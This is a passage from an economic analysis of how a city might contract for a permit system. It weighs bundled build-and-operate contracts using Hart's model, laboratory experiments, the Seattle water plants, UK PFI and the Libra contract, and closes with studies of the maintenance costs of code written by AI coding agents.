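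The customer will then be paying for its own hosting and support, so it should not owe the old supplier the full subscription. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner SaaS Escrow Considerations Part 2* (2017) says the parties often agree on a percentage reduction, because the customer can rarely find out what each part of the service costs the supplier.

Data can have its own escrow arrangement. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, requires domain registration companies to deposit their records on a schedule. Its *Registrar Data Escrow Deposit Verification* (2022) lists errors that the checks must catch, such as a partial deposit when a full one is due, or a date in the future. These checks are simple because every company uses the same format. The city could get much of the same protection by having its permit system send a full copy of the records to the city's own storage every night,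 in a documented format, and by occasionally trying to read a copy.

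## Making the builder run the system: theory and a laboratory test

Escrow, documentation and transition assistance all make it easier for the city to leave its contractor. The city could instead pay one firm a fixed price to build the system and then run it for eight years, which economists call bundling. A builder that pays the running costs has a reason to write code that is cheap to run and change, but also to save money in ways the city would dislike.

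### Two kinds of investment

The standard model comes from Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003), and its main example is a prison. The government contracts with a firm to build the prison, and then either that firm or another one runs it. The contract sets basic requirements, but within them the builder can make two investments that no court could verify.

The useful investment, *i*, makes the prison both better and cheaper to run, as a more pleasant and airier building might. The harmful investment, *e*, makes it cheaper to run but worse. Hart's example is an electric fence that lets the operator hire fewer guards, which may not be what the government had in mind. If *B* is the benefit to society and *C* the running cost, then

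*B* = *B*₀ + *β*(*i*) − *b*(*e*)

*C* = *C*₀ − *γ*(*i*) − *c*(*e*).

*B*₀ and *C*₀ are the benefit and running cost of a basic prison. The useful investment raises the benefit by *β*(*i*) and lowers the running cost by *γ*(*i*). The harmful one lowers the running cost by *c*(*e*) but also reduces the benefit by *b*(*e*). The builder spends *i* on the useful investment and *e* on the harmful one, for a total of *i* + *e*.

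Society does best when *B* − *C* − *i* − *e* is as large as possible. The builder should therefore increase *i* until one more unit of spending brings exactly one unit of benefit and savings combined:

*β*′(*i*) + *γ*′(*i*) = 1.

(The prime marks the gain from spending one more unit.) Hart assumes the harmful investment is never worth its cost to society, so the best value of *e* is zero.

Under separate contracts, the builder receives a fixed price *P*₀ and keeps *P*₀ − *i* − *e*. Either investment would lower its profit, so it makes neither. The government then auctions the job of running the prison and pays the winner the full running cost.

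Under a bundled contract, the builder receives a price *P* for everything and keeps *P* − *C* − *i* − *e*. It invests until

*γ*′(*i*) = 1 and *c*′(*e*) = 1.

These conditions include the savings in running costs but not *β* or *b*, because the quality of the prison doesn't affect the builder's payoff.

| | Useful investment | Harmful investment |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | The full amount | None |
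| Separate contracts | None | None |
| Bundled contract | Some, but too little | Too much |

Bundling is therefore the better choice when the government can specify the service more easily than the building. A well-specified service leaves the builder little room to lower quality, so most of the savings it finds will be useful. If the building is easier to specify, the government can require the useful features and hire a separate operator. Hart suggests, while admitting this is speculative, that prisons and schools suit separate contracts and hospitals may suit bundling.

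The permit system looks like a candidate for bundling, because a contract can specify how often the system must be available and how quickly it must process an application, while nobody has found a reliable way to specify code that is easy to change. The city should still keep its requirements for tests and documentation. Hart warns in a footnote that a bundled contract that leaves out the details of the building gives the builder more freedom to skimp on it, and that this could outweigh the better incentive.

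### The permit system under one contract

The careful build is a useful investment. As under a flat fee for all maintenance, the builder keeps the 60,000 a year that careful work saves, so it recovers the 80,000 it invested in about 16 months. The city does not need a code rating or an outside programmer to persuade the builder to work carefully. But if the contract covers only repairs and hosting, and not changes, the incentive is no stronger than under a warranty of the same length.

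A harmful investment might be a filter that rejects every unusual application to spare the builder's support staff from handling them. Suppose the filter costs 30,000 to write and saves the builder 15,000 a year, but costs applicants and the city 25,000 a year in wasted time. At the 3.5% discount rate used earlier, the builder's savings over eight years are worth 103,000, so it will write the filter unless the contract prevents it. The builder, applicants and city together are then about 99,000 worse off.

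Bundling is still much better, because the careful build brings a net gain of 332,000. Separate contracts would be the better choice only if the filter cost applicants and the city more than about 59,000 a year. The city could also set a target for how many valid applications the system accepts, but only if it thought of the problem before signing.

### Charging the builder for someone else's running costs

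In another footnote, Hart mentions that the government could create much the same incentive without bundling by tying the builder's pay to the price the government later pays the operator.

Suppose operators examine the permit system after delivery and bid 187,500 a year to run the quick build or 127,500 to run the careful one. Over eight years, the difference is worth 412,000. If the city deducts 20% of the value of the winning bid from the builder's pay, careful work saves the builder about 82,000, just enough to cover its cost. A cheap enough filter would still be a problem, because it would also lower the operators' bids.

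Hart objects that a court may not be able to verify the operator's price. That seems manageable if a city holds a public auction. It is harder to be sure that the bids reflect the code. In the model, operators know what the building will cost them to run, but a software firm might need months of study to learn what a system will cost to run. Bidders that skip the study will offer similar prices for both builds, so the builder's incentive disappears.

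Iossa and Martimort (2008), in *The Simple Micro-Economics of Public-Private Partnerships*, add that the buyer and the operator might collude to understate the builder's contribution. For example, the buyer could accept an inflated bid and share the larger deduction with the operator. A builder that runs the system itself does not face this risk.

### The laboratory test

Hart's model is difficult to test on real projects because nobody can verify the investments that matter. *Public–private partnerships versus traditional procurement* (Hoppe, Kusterer and Schmitz, 2013) instead reports a test with students at the University of Cologne. *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (Kusterer, 2014) gives the full design and results.

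The two main versions of the experiment had 176 participants in total, with 16 groups in each version. In the bundled version, one student played the buyer and three played contractors. In the separate version, one played the buyer, three played builders and three played operators. Every group stayed together for 20 rounds, and everyone knew when the last round would come.

In each round the contractors or builders named prices, the buyer picked one, and the winner decided which investments to make. The running cost started at 24 points, and each investment cost 4 points and cut it by 12. The useful investment also raised the buyer's benefit from 48 to 60, while the harmful one lowered it by 12. In the separate version, the operators saw the investments before naming their prices.

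Making only the useful investment gives the group 60 − 12 − 4 = 44 points, the highest possible total. Making both investments gives 40, and making neither gives 24. Hart's model predicts both investments under bundling and neither under separate contracts.

| | Bundled, all rounds | Separate, all rounds | Bundled, last round | Separate, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the useful investment | 98.8% | 49.1% | 100% | 6.3% |
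| Made the harmful investment | 95.0% | 2.5% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Average total for the group | 39.95 | 33.71 | 40.25 | 25.25 |
| Average for the buyer | 34.86 | 24.88 | 37.00 | 16.63 |

The last round fits the prediction almost perfectly, since 6.3% is one builder out of 16. Competition pushed the bundled contractors towards the investment that harmed the buyer. A contractor's total cost was 8 points with both investments and 16 with only the useful one. Three quarters of the winning prices were below 16, so those contractors would have lost money by making only the useful investment.

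The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the two contracts as Hart's model predicts, but it doesn't show that bundling is generally better, because the researchers chose numbers that made it better. If the harmful investment had cost the buyer more than 28 points instead of 12, separate contracts would have been better under the predicted choices. Given how often the separate builders actually made the useful investment, a loss of about 18 points would have been enough. Kusterer expects separate contracts to do better in such an experiment, but the researchers did not run one.

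### Why separate builders invested at all

The separate builders made the useful investment about half the time, although it cost them 4 points and they earned nothing for it under the contract. Kusterer compares this to an exchange of gifts, in which the buyer pays more than necessary and the builder responds with better work.

Buyers passed over the cheapest builder 63% of the time. When they did, the builder they chose made only the useful investment in 66% of cases. Judging from the overall figures, this happened about 18% of the time when the buyer took the lowest price. The screen did not show which builder had made which offer, but some builders seem to have made themselves recognisable by asking for a similar price each round.

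Fifteen of the 16 chosen builders made no investment in the last round, even though buyers were still paying generously. The chosen builders earned an average of 8.13 points in that round, compared with 6.97 over the whole game, so gratitude alone does not explain why builders invested earlier. In earlier rounds, a builder that skipped the investment saved 4 points but risked losing about 7 in the next round if the buyer went elsewhere. In the last round, that risk was gone.

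Expected repeat dealing therefore seems the best explanation for most of the 49.1%. It is hard to see what else could have made investment nearly vanish in a single round that everyone knew was the last. The explanation is not quite complete, though. Perfectly calculating players would have foreseen the last round, concluded that round 19 was not worth investing in either, and reasoned back to the start, so the builders must have expected some buyers to keep rewarding good work anyway. The researchers also did not measure the effect of repeat dealing directly by running a version in which buyers met new builders every round.

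Repeat dealing will probably be weaker for the permit system, because the buyers in the experiment saw the investments at once and had another purchase to make immediately afterwards. A city learns over several years how hard its code is to change, and it may not buy another permit system for eight. If careful work raises the contractor's chance of winning the next contract by *p*, and that contract would bring a profit of *V* in *n* years, the contractor will do careful work for the sake of its reputation only if

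*pV*/(1 + *r*)ⁿ > 80,000.

If *n* is eight years and *r* is 3.5%, *pV* has to exceed about 105,000. If the next contract would bring a profit of 200,000, careful work would have to raise the contractor's chance of winning it by 53 percentage points, which public buyers can rarely promise.

The city could strengthen the incentive by ordering the system in eight parts and having an outside programmer review each part before ordering the next. Skimping on one part would save the contractor about 10,000 but put its profit on all the remaining parts at risk. The last part would have the same problem as round 20, so the city should avoid leaving the most important code until the end, or should have other work to offer afterwards.

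### Which firm signs the contract

A bundled contractor is often a group of firms with different skills. The government can hire a builder, who then hires an operator, or hire an operator, who then hires a builder. Hart treats this choice as unimportant, but when Hoppe and colleagues tested both arrangements with another 224 students, the order mattered a great deal.

| | Builder hires operator | Operator hires builder |
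|---|---|---|
| Useful investment, all rounds | 85.9% | 28.4% |
| Harmful investment, all rounds | 75.6% | 14.4% |
| Useful investment, last round | 87.5% | 0% |
| Harmful investment, last round | 87.5% | 0% |

A builder benefits from lower running costs if it has to pay the operator. But if the operator hires the builder for a fixed price, the builder is in the same position as a separate contractor, and bundling has only moved the city's problem to the operator. In the last round, the operators in charge lost an average of 2.63 points because they paid their builders well and got no investment in return.

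So if a hosting company bids for the permit system and plans to have another firm write the code, the city should ask how that firm will be paid. The bundled contract gives little protection if the programmers receive a fixed sum on delivery and bear none of the later costs.

### How much risk to hand over

Running costs also depend on things the builder cannot control, such as a rise in hosting prices. Iossa and Martimort add this risk to the model. If a firm bears a share *s* of the running costs, it asks for an extra payment of

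*rσ*²*s*²/2,

where *r* now measures how much the firm dislikes risk and *σ*² how widely the costs vary. Since the share is squared, a firm that bears a quarter of the costs asks for only a sixteenth of the premium that it would want for bearing them all.

This suggests a cheaper arrangement for the permit system. The careful build is worthwhile for the builder if it keeps more than 80,000 of the 412,000 saving, or just over 19%. The city could therefore cover three quarters of the running costs and have the builder pay the rest. With these figures, the builder would then save too little from the filter to make it worth writing, although a cheaper harmful shortcut might still be profitable. The city would also have to audit the costs, because a builder that gets back three quarters of whatever it reports has less reason to keep its hours down.

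Bundling helps only with improvements that lower running costs. Translating every form into a second language would make the permit system better for residents but more expensive to maintain, so a builder who also runs the system has no reason to do it on its own initiative. Martimort and Pouyet likewise conclude that a buyer able to write performance contracts should bundle when better design saves operating costs, and otherwise contract for building and operation separately.

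A long contract can also commit the city to terms too early. If the city hires an operator separately, it can wait to settle the terms until it knows more about the work. Iossa and Martimort show that this flexibility can be worth more than bundling when better design saves only a little. Better design saves a lot in the permit system, but three quarters of the saving comes from changes that nobody can list when the contract is signed.

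### When the contractor knows more than the buyer

If the permit system proves expensive to change, the city may not be able to tell whether the code is bad or the request was unusually difficult. Iossa and Martimort (2012), in *Risk allocation and the costs and benefits of public–private partnerships*, show that this uncertainty can make bundling the worse choice.

In Iossa and Martimort's model, a single contract to build and run the system is always better than two separate ones if both sides can see what went wrong. If only the contractor can see it, the buyer has to refuse most compensation for bad luck, or the contractor will design carelessly and claim to have been unlucky. But once the system is built, its design is fixed, and both sides may gain by renegotiating so that the contractor carries less risk. A contractor that expects this takes less care from the start. When the uncertainty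 is large enough, two separate contracts do better, and Iossa and Martimort give complex IT projects as an example.

Hoppe and Schmitz (2012), in *Public-private partnerships versus traditional procurement*, look at the cost of adapting a service later, which is close to the permit system's main problem. A builder can make an effort to find a design that is easier to adapt, and the buyer sees only an imperfect signal of that effort. If the signal is right with probability *π* and the effort costs *k*, a separate builder will make the effort only for a bonus of at least

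*k*/(2*π* − 1).

A bonus of 100,000 is just enough if the programmer can tell careful code from quick code 90% of the time, as with a retention that depends on an outside programmer's test. A careful builder receives the bonus 90% of the time, so the city pays 90,000 on average to secure 80,000 of care. If the programmer is right only 60% of the time, the bonus rises to 400,000 and its average cost to 240,000.

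A builder that will also run the system may need no bonus for making it easy to adapt. It expects to learn the cost of each adaptation before the city does, and to keep the difference when the city offers more. An easily adapted design makes that difference larger. The drawback is that the builder spends money to learn these costs early, purely to bargain better, when it would have learned them anyway by running the system. Hoppe and Schmitz conclude that the buyer should prefer separate contracts for building and running when it can measure the builder's effort precisely, and a single contract when it can't. The evidence behind the ratings of code maintainability is weak, so they may not measure that effort precisely, which suggests a single contract.

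The city could also pay to find out the costs itself. *Public-Private Partnerships, Asymmetric Information, and Incomplete Contracts* (Schmitz, 2025) models a buyer that works closely enough with its contractor to do this. Suppose a change is worth 40,000 to the city and could cost the contractor anything from nothing to 50,000, with every amount equally likely. A city that doesn't know the cost does best to offer 20,000. The contractor then refuses any change that would cost it between 20,000 and 40,000, even though the change would be worth more to the city than it costs.

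An expert who could discover the true cost would prevent these refusals and add 4,000 to the expected joint gain. But once the contract is running, the city would be willing to pay the expert up to 8,000, because it would also capture profit that would otherwise go to the contractor. A contractor that expects this asks for a higher price at the start. If the expert costs 6,000, the city ends up 2,000 worse off than it would have been without the expert.

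## Making the builder run the system: the record in infrastructure and IT

Real bundled contracts can last for decades and can fail in ways the laboratory test didn't cover, such as when the builder threatens to abandon the contract. The evidence is fairly encouraging for water plants and aircraft engines but worse for software. In 2003 the UK government turned against its main form of bundling for IT.

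### A water plant in Seattle

An American city that needs a water treatment plant usually pays one firm to design it and another to build it, then runs it with its own staff. Under a design-build-operate contract, a single company or consortium does all three jobs. Seattle tried this in the 1990s for a plant on the Tolt River. WaterWorld's *Seattle Design/Build Project Helps Lower Costs* explains that the city's utility first estimated the cost of a conventional project, then invited contractors to bid for design, construction and 25 years of operation. The city financed the plant and kept ownership.

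The winning bid was expected to save 40%, or $70 million. By the time of Seattle Public Utilities' *Cedar Water Treatment Facilities* (2005), a briefing for the city council, the estimate had fallen to 33%:

| | Conventional project, estimated | Design-build-operate |
|---|---|---|
| Building the plant | $115 million | $77.5 million |
| Running it for 25 years | $56 million | $36 million (forecast) |
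| City's oversight of the operator | None listed | $1.3 million |
| Total | $171 million | $115 million |

Two thirds of the saving came from construction, although in Hart's account a builder who will also run the plant spends more on construction to save later. The builder at Tolt may have done this too, while other factors made the project cheaper overall. The utility's explanations include closer work between designers and builders, automation and bulk buying, but also foreign firms' eagerness to enter the American water market. A low bid made to enter a market saves the city money without making the plant more efficient.

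Seattle used the same kind of contract for a second plant, Cedar, and estimated a saving of 27%. The contractor had to correct any substandard construction discovered while it ran the plant, and to pay damages if the treated water fell below the agreed standard. The city kept the risks that the contractor couldn't control, such as the quality of the untreated water and changes in the law. Cedar also had to pass a 14-day acceptance test before the operating payments began. Such a short test can miss many faults, but this matters less when the contractor has to pay to fix them later.

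The $36 million for running Tolt was still a forecast in 2005, and there appears to be no published total for the full term. According to the Seattle Water Supply System Operating Board's *Minutes March 6, 2025* (2025), the operator, American Water, was leaving this line of work because it was unprofitable. It had staffed Tolt at minimum levels. The utility expected its own running costs to be higher because it planned to employ more people and pay them better. The board's *Minutes February 5, 2026* (2026) confirm that the city took over on 1 January 2026.

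Minimum staffing might have been efficient, or it might have been a small case of Hart's harmful investment. The city could test the water every day, but it is harder to specify how many spare staff a plant needs for a bad week. Seattle still seems to have done well. Even with no operating saving, the construction saving would have left it about $36 million better off than under its conventional estimate, if that estimate was right.

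### The Private Finance Initiative

The UK's Private Finance Initiative (PFI) also made the contractor raise the money. A typical PFI company borrowed to build a hospital or school, then maintained it for 25 to 30 years in return for a regular payment from the public body. The payments started only when the building opened, so a delay cost the company income while it still owed interest on its loans.

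Making builders run what they build seems to have worked very well during construction. HM Treasury's *PFI* (2003) reported on 61 large projects, excluding IT, and found that 88% had opened on time or early. Earlier research had found that about 70% of conventional government construction projects were late. The regular payment to the contractor had changed in a fifth of the PFI projects, always because the public body had changed its requirements and never because construction had cost more than expected.

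The comparison probably makes PFI look somewhat better than it is. The projects in the sample took an average of about 22 months from advertisement to signed contract, and hospitals took 40. After negotiating for that long, a company should know what it has agreed to build and when it can finish.

The National Audit Office's *Lessons from PFI and other projects* (2011) found no clear data showing that PFI gave better or worse value than other methods, partly because departments had not evaluated their finished projects systematically. It also described the long contracts as relatively inflexible and warned that contractors could earn high margins when a public body needed to use a building differently. That warning matters for the permit system because most of the saving from careful work there comes from later changes.

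The government stopped using PFI for new projects in 2018, but existing contracts continue, and those signed in the late 1990s are now reaching their end. An operator has the least incentive to invest near the end of a contract, as does a vendor paid a flat fee for software maintenance, so it may patch a worn-out roof and leave the public body to pay for a new one. To prevent this, a contract can require an inspection several years before it ends and let the public body withhold payments until the operator has made the repairs. There is much more evidence about how promptly PFI buildings opened than about their condition when operators hand them back.

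### Aircraft engines paid for by the hour

If an airline pays for engine maintenance under a time-and-materials contract, the manufacturer earns more from an unreliable engine. The airline can instead use a performance-based contract and pay a fee for every hour the engine flies, so the manufacturer loses money when the engine is in the workshop.

Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine (2012), in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability*, compared the two using records from Rolls-Royce. According to a 2009 draft of the paper, the data covered 763 engines belonging to 62 customers and 1,076 removals of those engines from aircraft over five years. The paper measured reliability as the average flying hours between removals.

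The plain averages favour the old kind of contract. Engines on time-and-materials contracts flew about 3,710 hours between removals, and those on hourly fees about 3,370. But airlines choose their contracts, and an airline that expects trouble has more reason to want an hourly fee. To allow for this, Guajardo and colleagues used two linked equations. Slightly simplified, the first is

reliability = *a* + *b* × (age and model of the engine) + *δz* + *ε*,

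where *z* is 1 for an engine on an hourly fee and 0 for any other, *δ* is the effect of the contract, and *ε* stands for everything the data leave out. The second equation predicts which contract the airline will choose, partly from the size of its fleet. The method lets the unexplained parts of the two equations be correlated, so that a hidden cause of both unreliability and the choice of an hourly fee does not get counted as an effect of the fee.

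With this correction, the hourly fee raised reliability by 25% to 40%, compared with 10% to 25% in the 2009 draft. I trust the direction of the effect more than its size, because the uncorrected comparison shows the opposite effect and the estimate changed a lot between versions. The method also assumes that fleet size affects reliability only through the choice of contract, but large airlines may look after their engines better under any contract.

 

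The results suggest that the improvement came from more frequent scheduled maintenance and more care each time. Both kinds of contract covered the same engine models, so the study is mainly evidence about how a manufacturer maintains a product it has already designed. For the permit system, the nearest equivalent is a supplier that tidies the code while maintaining it, rather than one that chooses the careful build at the start.

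### Why PFI did not suit IT

The Treasury's 2003 paper treated IT separately and concluded that PFI might not be the right way to buy it. The paper gave several reasons, and most apply to the permit system.

The first was that IT needs change too fast. A hospital ward has to be warm and dry in its tenth year, much as in its first, but a permit system has to change whenever the council changes its rules. Hart's case for bundling depends on the buyer being able to specify the service, and few departments could do that for the ten years a typical IT contract lasted.

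IT also depends on the buyer's other systems. If permit payments fail after the city changes its accounting software, the city and the contractor can each plausibly blame the other, which makes it hard to enforce a contract that puts the risk of failure on the contractor. Replacing the contractor is difficult for a similar reason. The Treasury noted that a department often couldn't bring in a second IT supplier in time, which left it in a weak position when the first one performed badly. This problem had not arisen in the vast majority of other PFI projects.

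The remaining reasons are financial. Banks that lend for a hospital examine the plans closely because they lose money if the project fails. Few outside lenders would finance IT projects, so the government lost this check, and small firms that could not fund months or years of development themselves struggled to bid. There was also less to finance, because the assets in an IT project often made up less than a third of its total value and running costs made up the rest. A contractor might also replace the computers more than once in ten years. A long contract financed by a large loan makes more sense for a building that will last the whole term.

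The Treasury backed up these arguments with a small survey. It approached 16 working IT projects, and 11 replied in full. Some 75% of projects met or exceeded users' expectations, but managers reported that only 22% were delivering at least 80% of the benefits originally defined. Of the more successful projects, 54% had renegotiated their contracts to make them more flexible.

The survey is less convincing than the general arguments. Its percentages seem to come from very few answers. Six projects out of eight would give 75%, and two out of nine would give 22%, so one different reply could move either figure by more than ten points. The Treasury took the renegotiations as a sign that projects did better when they moved away from PFI. That may be true, but the 54% is hard to interpret because the survey does not give the share of unsuccessful projects that renegotiated.

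### Libra: a builder that could afford to leave

Magistrates' courts handle about 95% of criminal cases in England and Wales. After two failed attempts at a national IT system for them, the Lord Chancellor's Department decided in 1996 to use PFI for a third, called Libra. The contractor would supply computers and a network, write case-management software, and run everything, and would be paid mostly through a charge per case.

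The National Audit Office's *New IT systems for Magistrates' Courts* (2003) reports that nineteen firms expressed interest in the contract, but only ICL submitted a final bid. ICL also developed Horizon, another system that began as a PFI contract.

| Date | Event | Contract price | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | ICL bids | £146 million | 11 years |
| December 1998 | ICL and the department sign | £184 million | 10.5 years |
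| May 2000 | They sign a revised contract | £319 million | 14.5 years |
| February 2002 | ICL quotes again for the whole system | £400 million, then £384 million | To March 2007 |
| July 2002 | ICL keeps only the computers and network, and other firms are to provide the software | £318 million, of which £232 million for ICL's part | 8.5 years |

Some of the increase paid for more service. The revised contract of 2000 included £112 million for four extra years, and the number of computers later rose from 5,000 to 11,000. Even so, the annual price rose from about £17.5 million in the first contract to £37 million in the 2002 plan. The department's own costs and other additions brought the total for that plan to £390 million.

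ICL got its first renegotiation by threatening to leave. Ten months after signing, it forecast a deficit of £39 million over the life of the contract, but leaving would have cost it at most £10 million. In 2001 it missed the deadline for delivering the software to the first court. The contract set damages for this at £2,000 a day, up to £200,000. ICL then forecast a loss of up to £200 million and said its parent company, Fujitsu, would abandon the contract unless the department negotiated to cover the loss. The contract limited damages to £40 million, and the department had no developed plan for managing without ICL.

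A bundled contract therefore makes the builder bear later costs only up to the amount it would lose by leaving. Suppose the permit system's contractor agrees to a fixed price based on the careful build, then delivers the quick one. In the first year, running the system costs the contractor 60,000 more than planned. It then threatens to leave unless the city covers the extra cost from then on, and the city agrees because nobody else is ready to take over. The contractor has saved 80,000 on the build and lost 60,000 running the system, so it is 20,000 better off than if it had built carefully.

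The contractor's threat to leave would not have been credible if leaving cost it more than its losses over the remaining seven years, about 367,000 when discounted at 3.5%. A high liability limit could make leaving that expensive, but it would raise the price of every bid, and a small firm might go bankrupt before paying. The city could instead weaken the threat by making sure it can get the source code, the documentation and a second supplier, so escrow and exit plans matter even when the builder is supposed to stay.

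Libra had other problems besides bundling. ICL had planned to reuse software from the previous failed project, and decided only after signing that it couldn't. It then started programming before it had a full specification. The department had no authority to make the independent committees that ran the courts adopt the same working practices. Libra also doesn't show whether a builder that runs its own software writes better code, because ICL never delivered the court software.

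Some parts of the arrangement worked. Since most payments depended on delivery, ICL received only £7 million for the abandoned software and had to write off £32.5 million. It also installed the computers and network on schedule, though computers and email are much easier to specify than software for running a court. Of the 36 committees that had the new equipment by then, 25 rated it better than their old equipment.

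Recovery was slow under the other contracts. In October 2003 Accenture won a five-year, £38.5 million contract to provide the court software as a service, according to Hansard (2003). The Law Gazette reports that a parliamentary committee called Libra "one of the worst private finance initiative deals" it had seen. The Register's *No end in sight for Libra* (2007) reports that the case system was running in only 16 of about 370 courts by February 2007.

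The department had chosen this software as a stopgap that would last at least until 2007. In February 2026, the courts service was still building tools to move data out of Libra and other old systems (HMCTS, *Leaving the legacy behind*, 2026). A buyer that skimps on maintainability because a system is meant to be temporary may still be paying the extra costs 20 years later.

### Hosted software and teams that run what they build

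Hosted software is a more common form of bundling today. The subscription works much like a flat fee that has to cover hosting, repairs and most changes, so the supplier keeps whatever it saves by writing tidy code.

This incentive is stronger when many customers share one product. Suppose 40 cities subscribe to the same permit system and each changes its fees once a year. If the fee rule is scattered through the code and each change takes 20 hours, the supplier spends 800 hours a year on fees, so it has good reason to turn them into a setting that each city's clerks can edit. A subscription also avoids some of PFI's problems, because the customer does not have to predict its needs ten years ahead and can leave when its term ends, if it can get its data out.

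The customer gives up some control in return. A supplier can cut its costs by dropping a feature that only three cities use, or by answering support requests more slowly, and both are harmful investments in Hart's sense. The supplier also has no duty to pass on its savings when the subscription is renewed. It loses its incentive to cut costs on any custom additions that it builds and maintains at an hourly rate.

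Direct evidence on whether this arrangement reduces deferred costs is hard to find. Guajardo and colleagues list hosted software among the areas where performance-based contracts have become popular, but they measured only engines. Engines are also an imperfect comparison, because an engine manufacturer loses its hourly fee as soon as the engine stops flying, while a software supplier usually collects its subscription during an outage and gives the buyer a small credit.

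Some companies apply the same idea to their own staff. The programmers who write a service also answer the alarm when it fails at night, a practice Amazon made famous with the slogan "you build it, you run it". The penalty for careless work is lost sleep rather than money, and the programmers learn of the problem within days, whereas a contractor might never hear what its code cost the buyer. The incentive is weaker for problems that take years to appear, since the programmer may have changed jobs by then. Companies that work this way also tend to adopt automated tests and frequent small releases at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from putting the programmers on call.

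## What AI coding agents leave behind when their tests pass

In the examples so far, people wrote the permit system's code. If the contractor gives most of the programming to a coding agent, the city needs to know which deferred costs to expect, because each contract term covers only some of them. For example, a warranty doesn't cover code that is slow to modify, and a good code rating is little help if nobody at the contractor can explain how the system works.

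### The same task from two starting points

Suppose an agent adds a discount for charities to the permit system, and its next change to the fees goes wrong. The first change may have left the code in a bad state, or the second may have been hard anyway. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* by giving agents the same task twice. The agent started once from code in which human developers had made the earlier changes, and once from code in which it had made them itself.

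Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 episodes from 50 open-source Python projects. Each episode is a sequence of three real changes from a project's history, each with a written instruction and tests hidden from the agent. The researchers replayed the developers' own changes in order and kept an episode only if the tests for earlier changes still passed, apart from a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails after an agent has done the work, the cause is something the agent did or failed to do.

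Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each attempted the tasks with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. This produced 1,996 pairs of results for the second and third tasks. In each pair, *A* is 1 if the agent succeeds when starting from its own code and 0 if it fails, and *D* is scored the same way for the developers' code. The average of *A* − *D* measures the effect of inheriting its own code instead of the developers'.

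Pairs with the same result in both runs add nothing to this average. If success means passing the new task's tests and every earlier test, agents succeeded only from the developers' code in 346 pairs and only from their own in 66. The average is therefore

(66 − 346)/1,996 ≈ −0.140,

or 14.0 percentage points worse. On the new task alone, agents did 5.6 points worse from their own code. Luck explains little of this. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, and in the other direction.

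The table uses the stricter definition of success and groups the pairs by the state of the code the agent had left for itself.

| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All second and third tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 |
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 |
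| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 |
| Passed all earlier tests, and next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 |

Two thirds of the starting points already failed earlier tests. Agents almost never fixed these failures, but they had not been asked to and could not see the tests. The old failures also hindered new work, as agents solved the new task 7.6 points less often when they started from this code. In one project, an agent split a text into lines and lost the line endings, which failed the hidden tests. During the next task, it found its own faulty logic and reused it.

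When the inherited code passed every earlier test and the next task was not already solved, the disadvantage disappeared. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +6.1 points, so any remaining disadvantage on tasks like these is probably very small.

### How much of this would a buyer have accepted?

A buyer with good tests would have rejected much of the failing code. The agents failed the first task's hidden tests about 57% of the time, averaged over the ten combinations of system and model, but the benchmark still carried their work into the next task. In 28% of the cases where the inherited code failed earlier tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task.

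The 14-point loss therefore mostly shows the risk of accepting an agent's work without adequate tests. More capable models would presumably fail fewer first tasks and leave fewer failures behind. For the permit system, the city could require the contractor to run every earlier test after each change and to hand over the tests with the code. The agents in the benchmark had no chance to run the earlier tests, so they may have broken things they could easily have repaired.

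The code that passed its tests is more relevant to deferred costs, and the result for that code is encouraging but narrow. The tasks in this group were easier, as the success rates from the developers' code show. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, compared with 30,000 in the permit system's quick build, and the developers' typical change touched 17 lines. An agent can hardly scatter forty copies of a fee rule through a project that small in two short changes. The same agent also always made the next change, so the study does not show whether a person would have found the code easy to follow.

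One of its cases does resemble the fee rule. An agent had to update a scheduling program for a newer version of Python. The human developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task used. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, other code in the file relied on the shared definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed with errors unrelated to the request. If this happened to the city, the contractor could argue that the original work met its specification and that the repair was a new job, outside the warranty.

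### When people take over the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers have more trouble extending code that others wrote with AI. Developers first added a feature to a small Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these versions to new developers, who had to extend them without AI. The new developers received only versions that had passed the acceptance tests, so the trial matches a buyer's position more closely than SWE-Maintain does.

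Seventy-five developers, most of them professionals, finished the second task. The median time was 136 minutes for those who had received AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. The differences in time, code quality and test coverage were not statistically significant.

The trial could reliably detect only large effects. Its 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, which is 22% of the 173 minutes. If maintenance costs for the careful permit system rose by 22%, the city would pay about 28,000 more a year, or roughly 190,000 over eight years at the 3.5% discount rate. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a penalty large enough to matter to a buyer, although its results show no sign of one.

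The study also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Most participants used assistants that completed lines of code or answered questions, and they chose what to keep. A contractor that lets an agent write a whole system and reads little of the code is in a different position.

One participant, pushing the AI as far as it would go, added 10,788 lines to the original application, which had about 2,500. About 90% of the added lines were comments, tests and a large library. This version had the second-highest score in its group on CodeHealth, the quality measure from CodeScene, where Borg works. A score that averages the quality of files can stay high while the amount of code grows, so a contract that uses one should also require the contractor to justify unusual growth.

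### What scanners find, and what they miss

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected AI-written commits (saved sets of code changes) from real public projects rather than set tasks, and ran automatic scanners on the code before and after each commit. The first version of the paper covered 304,362 commits and reported that more than 15% of each AI tool's commits introduced a problem. The revised version covers 302,579 commits and puts the overall share at 9.1%, ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

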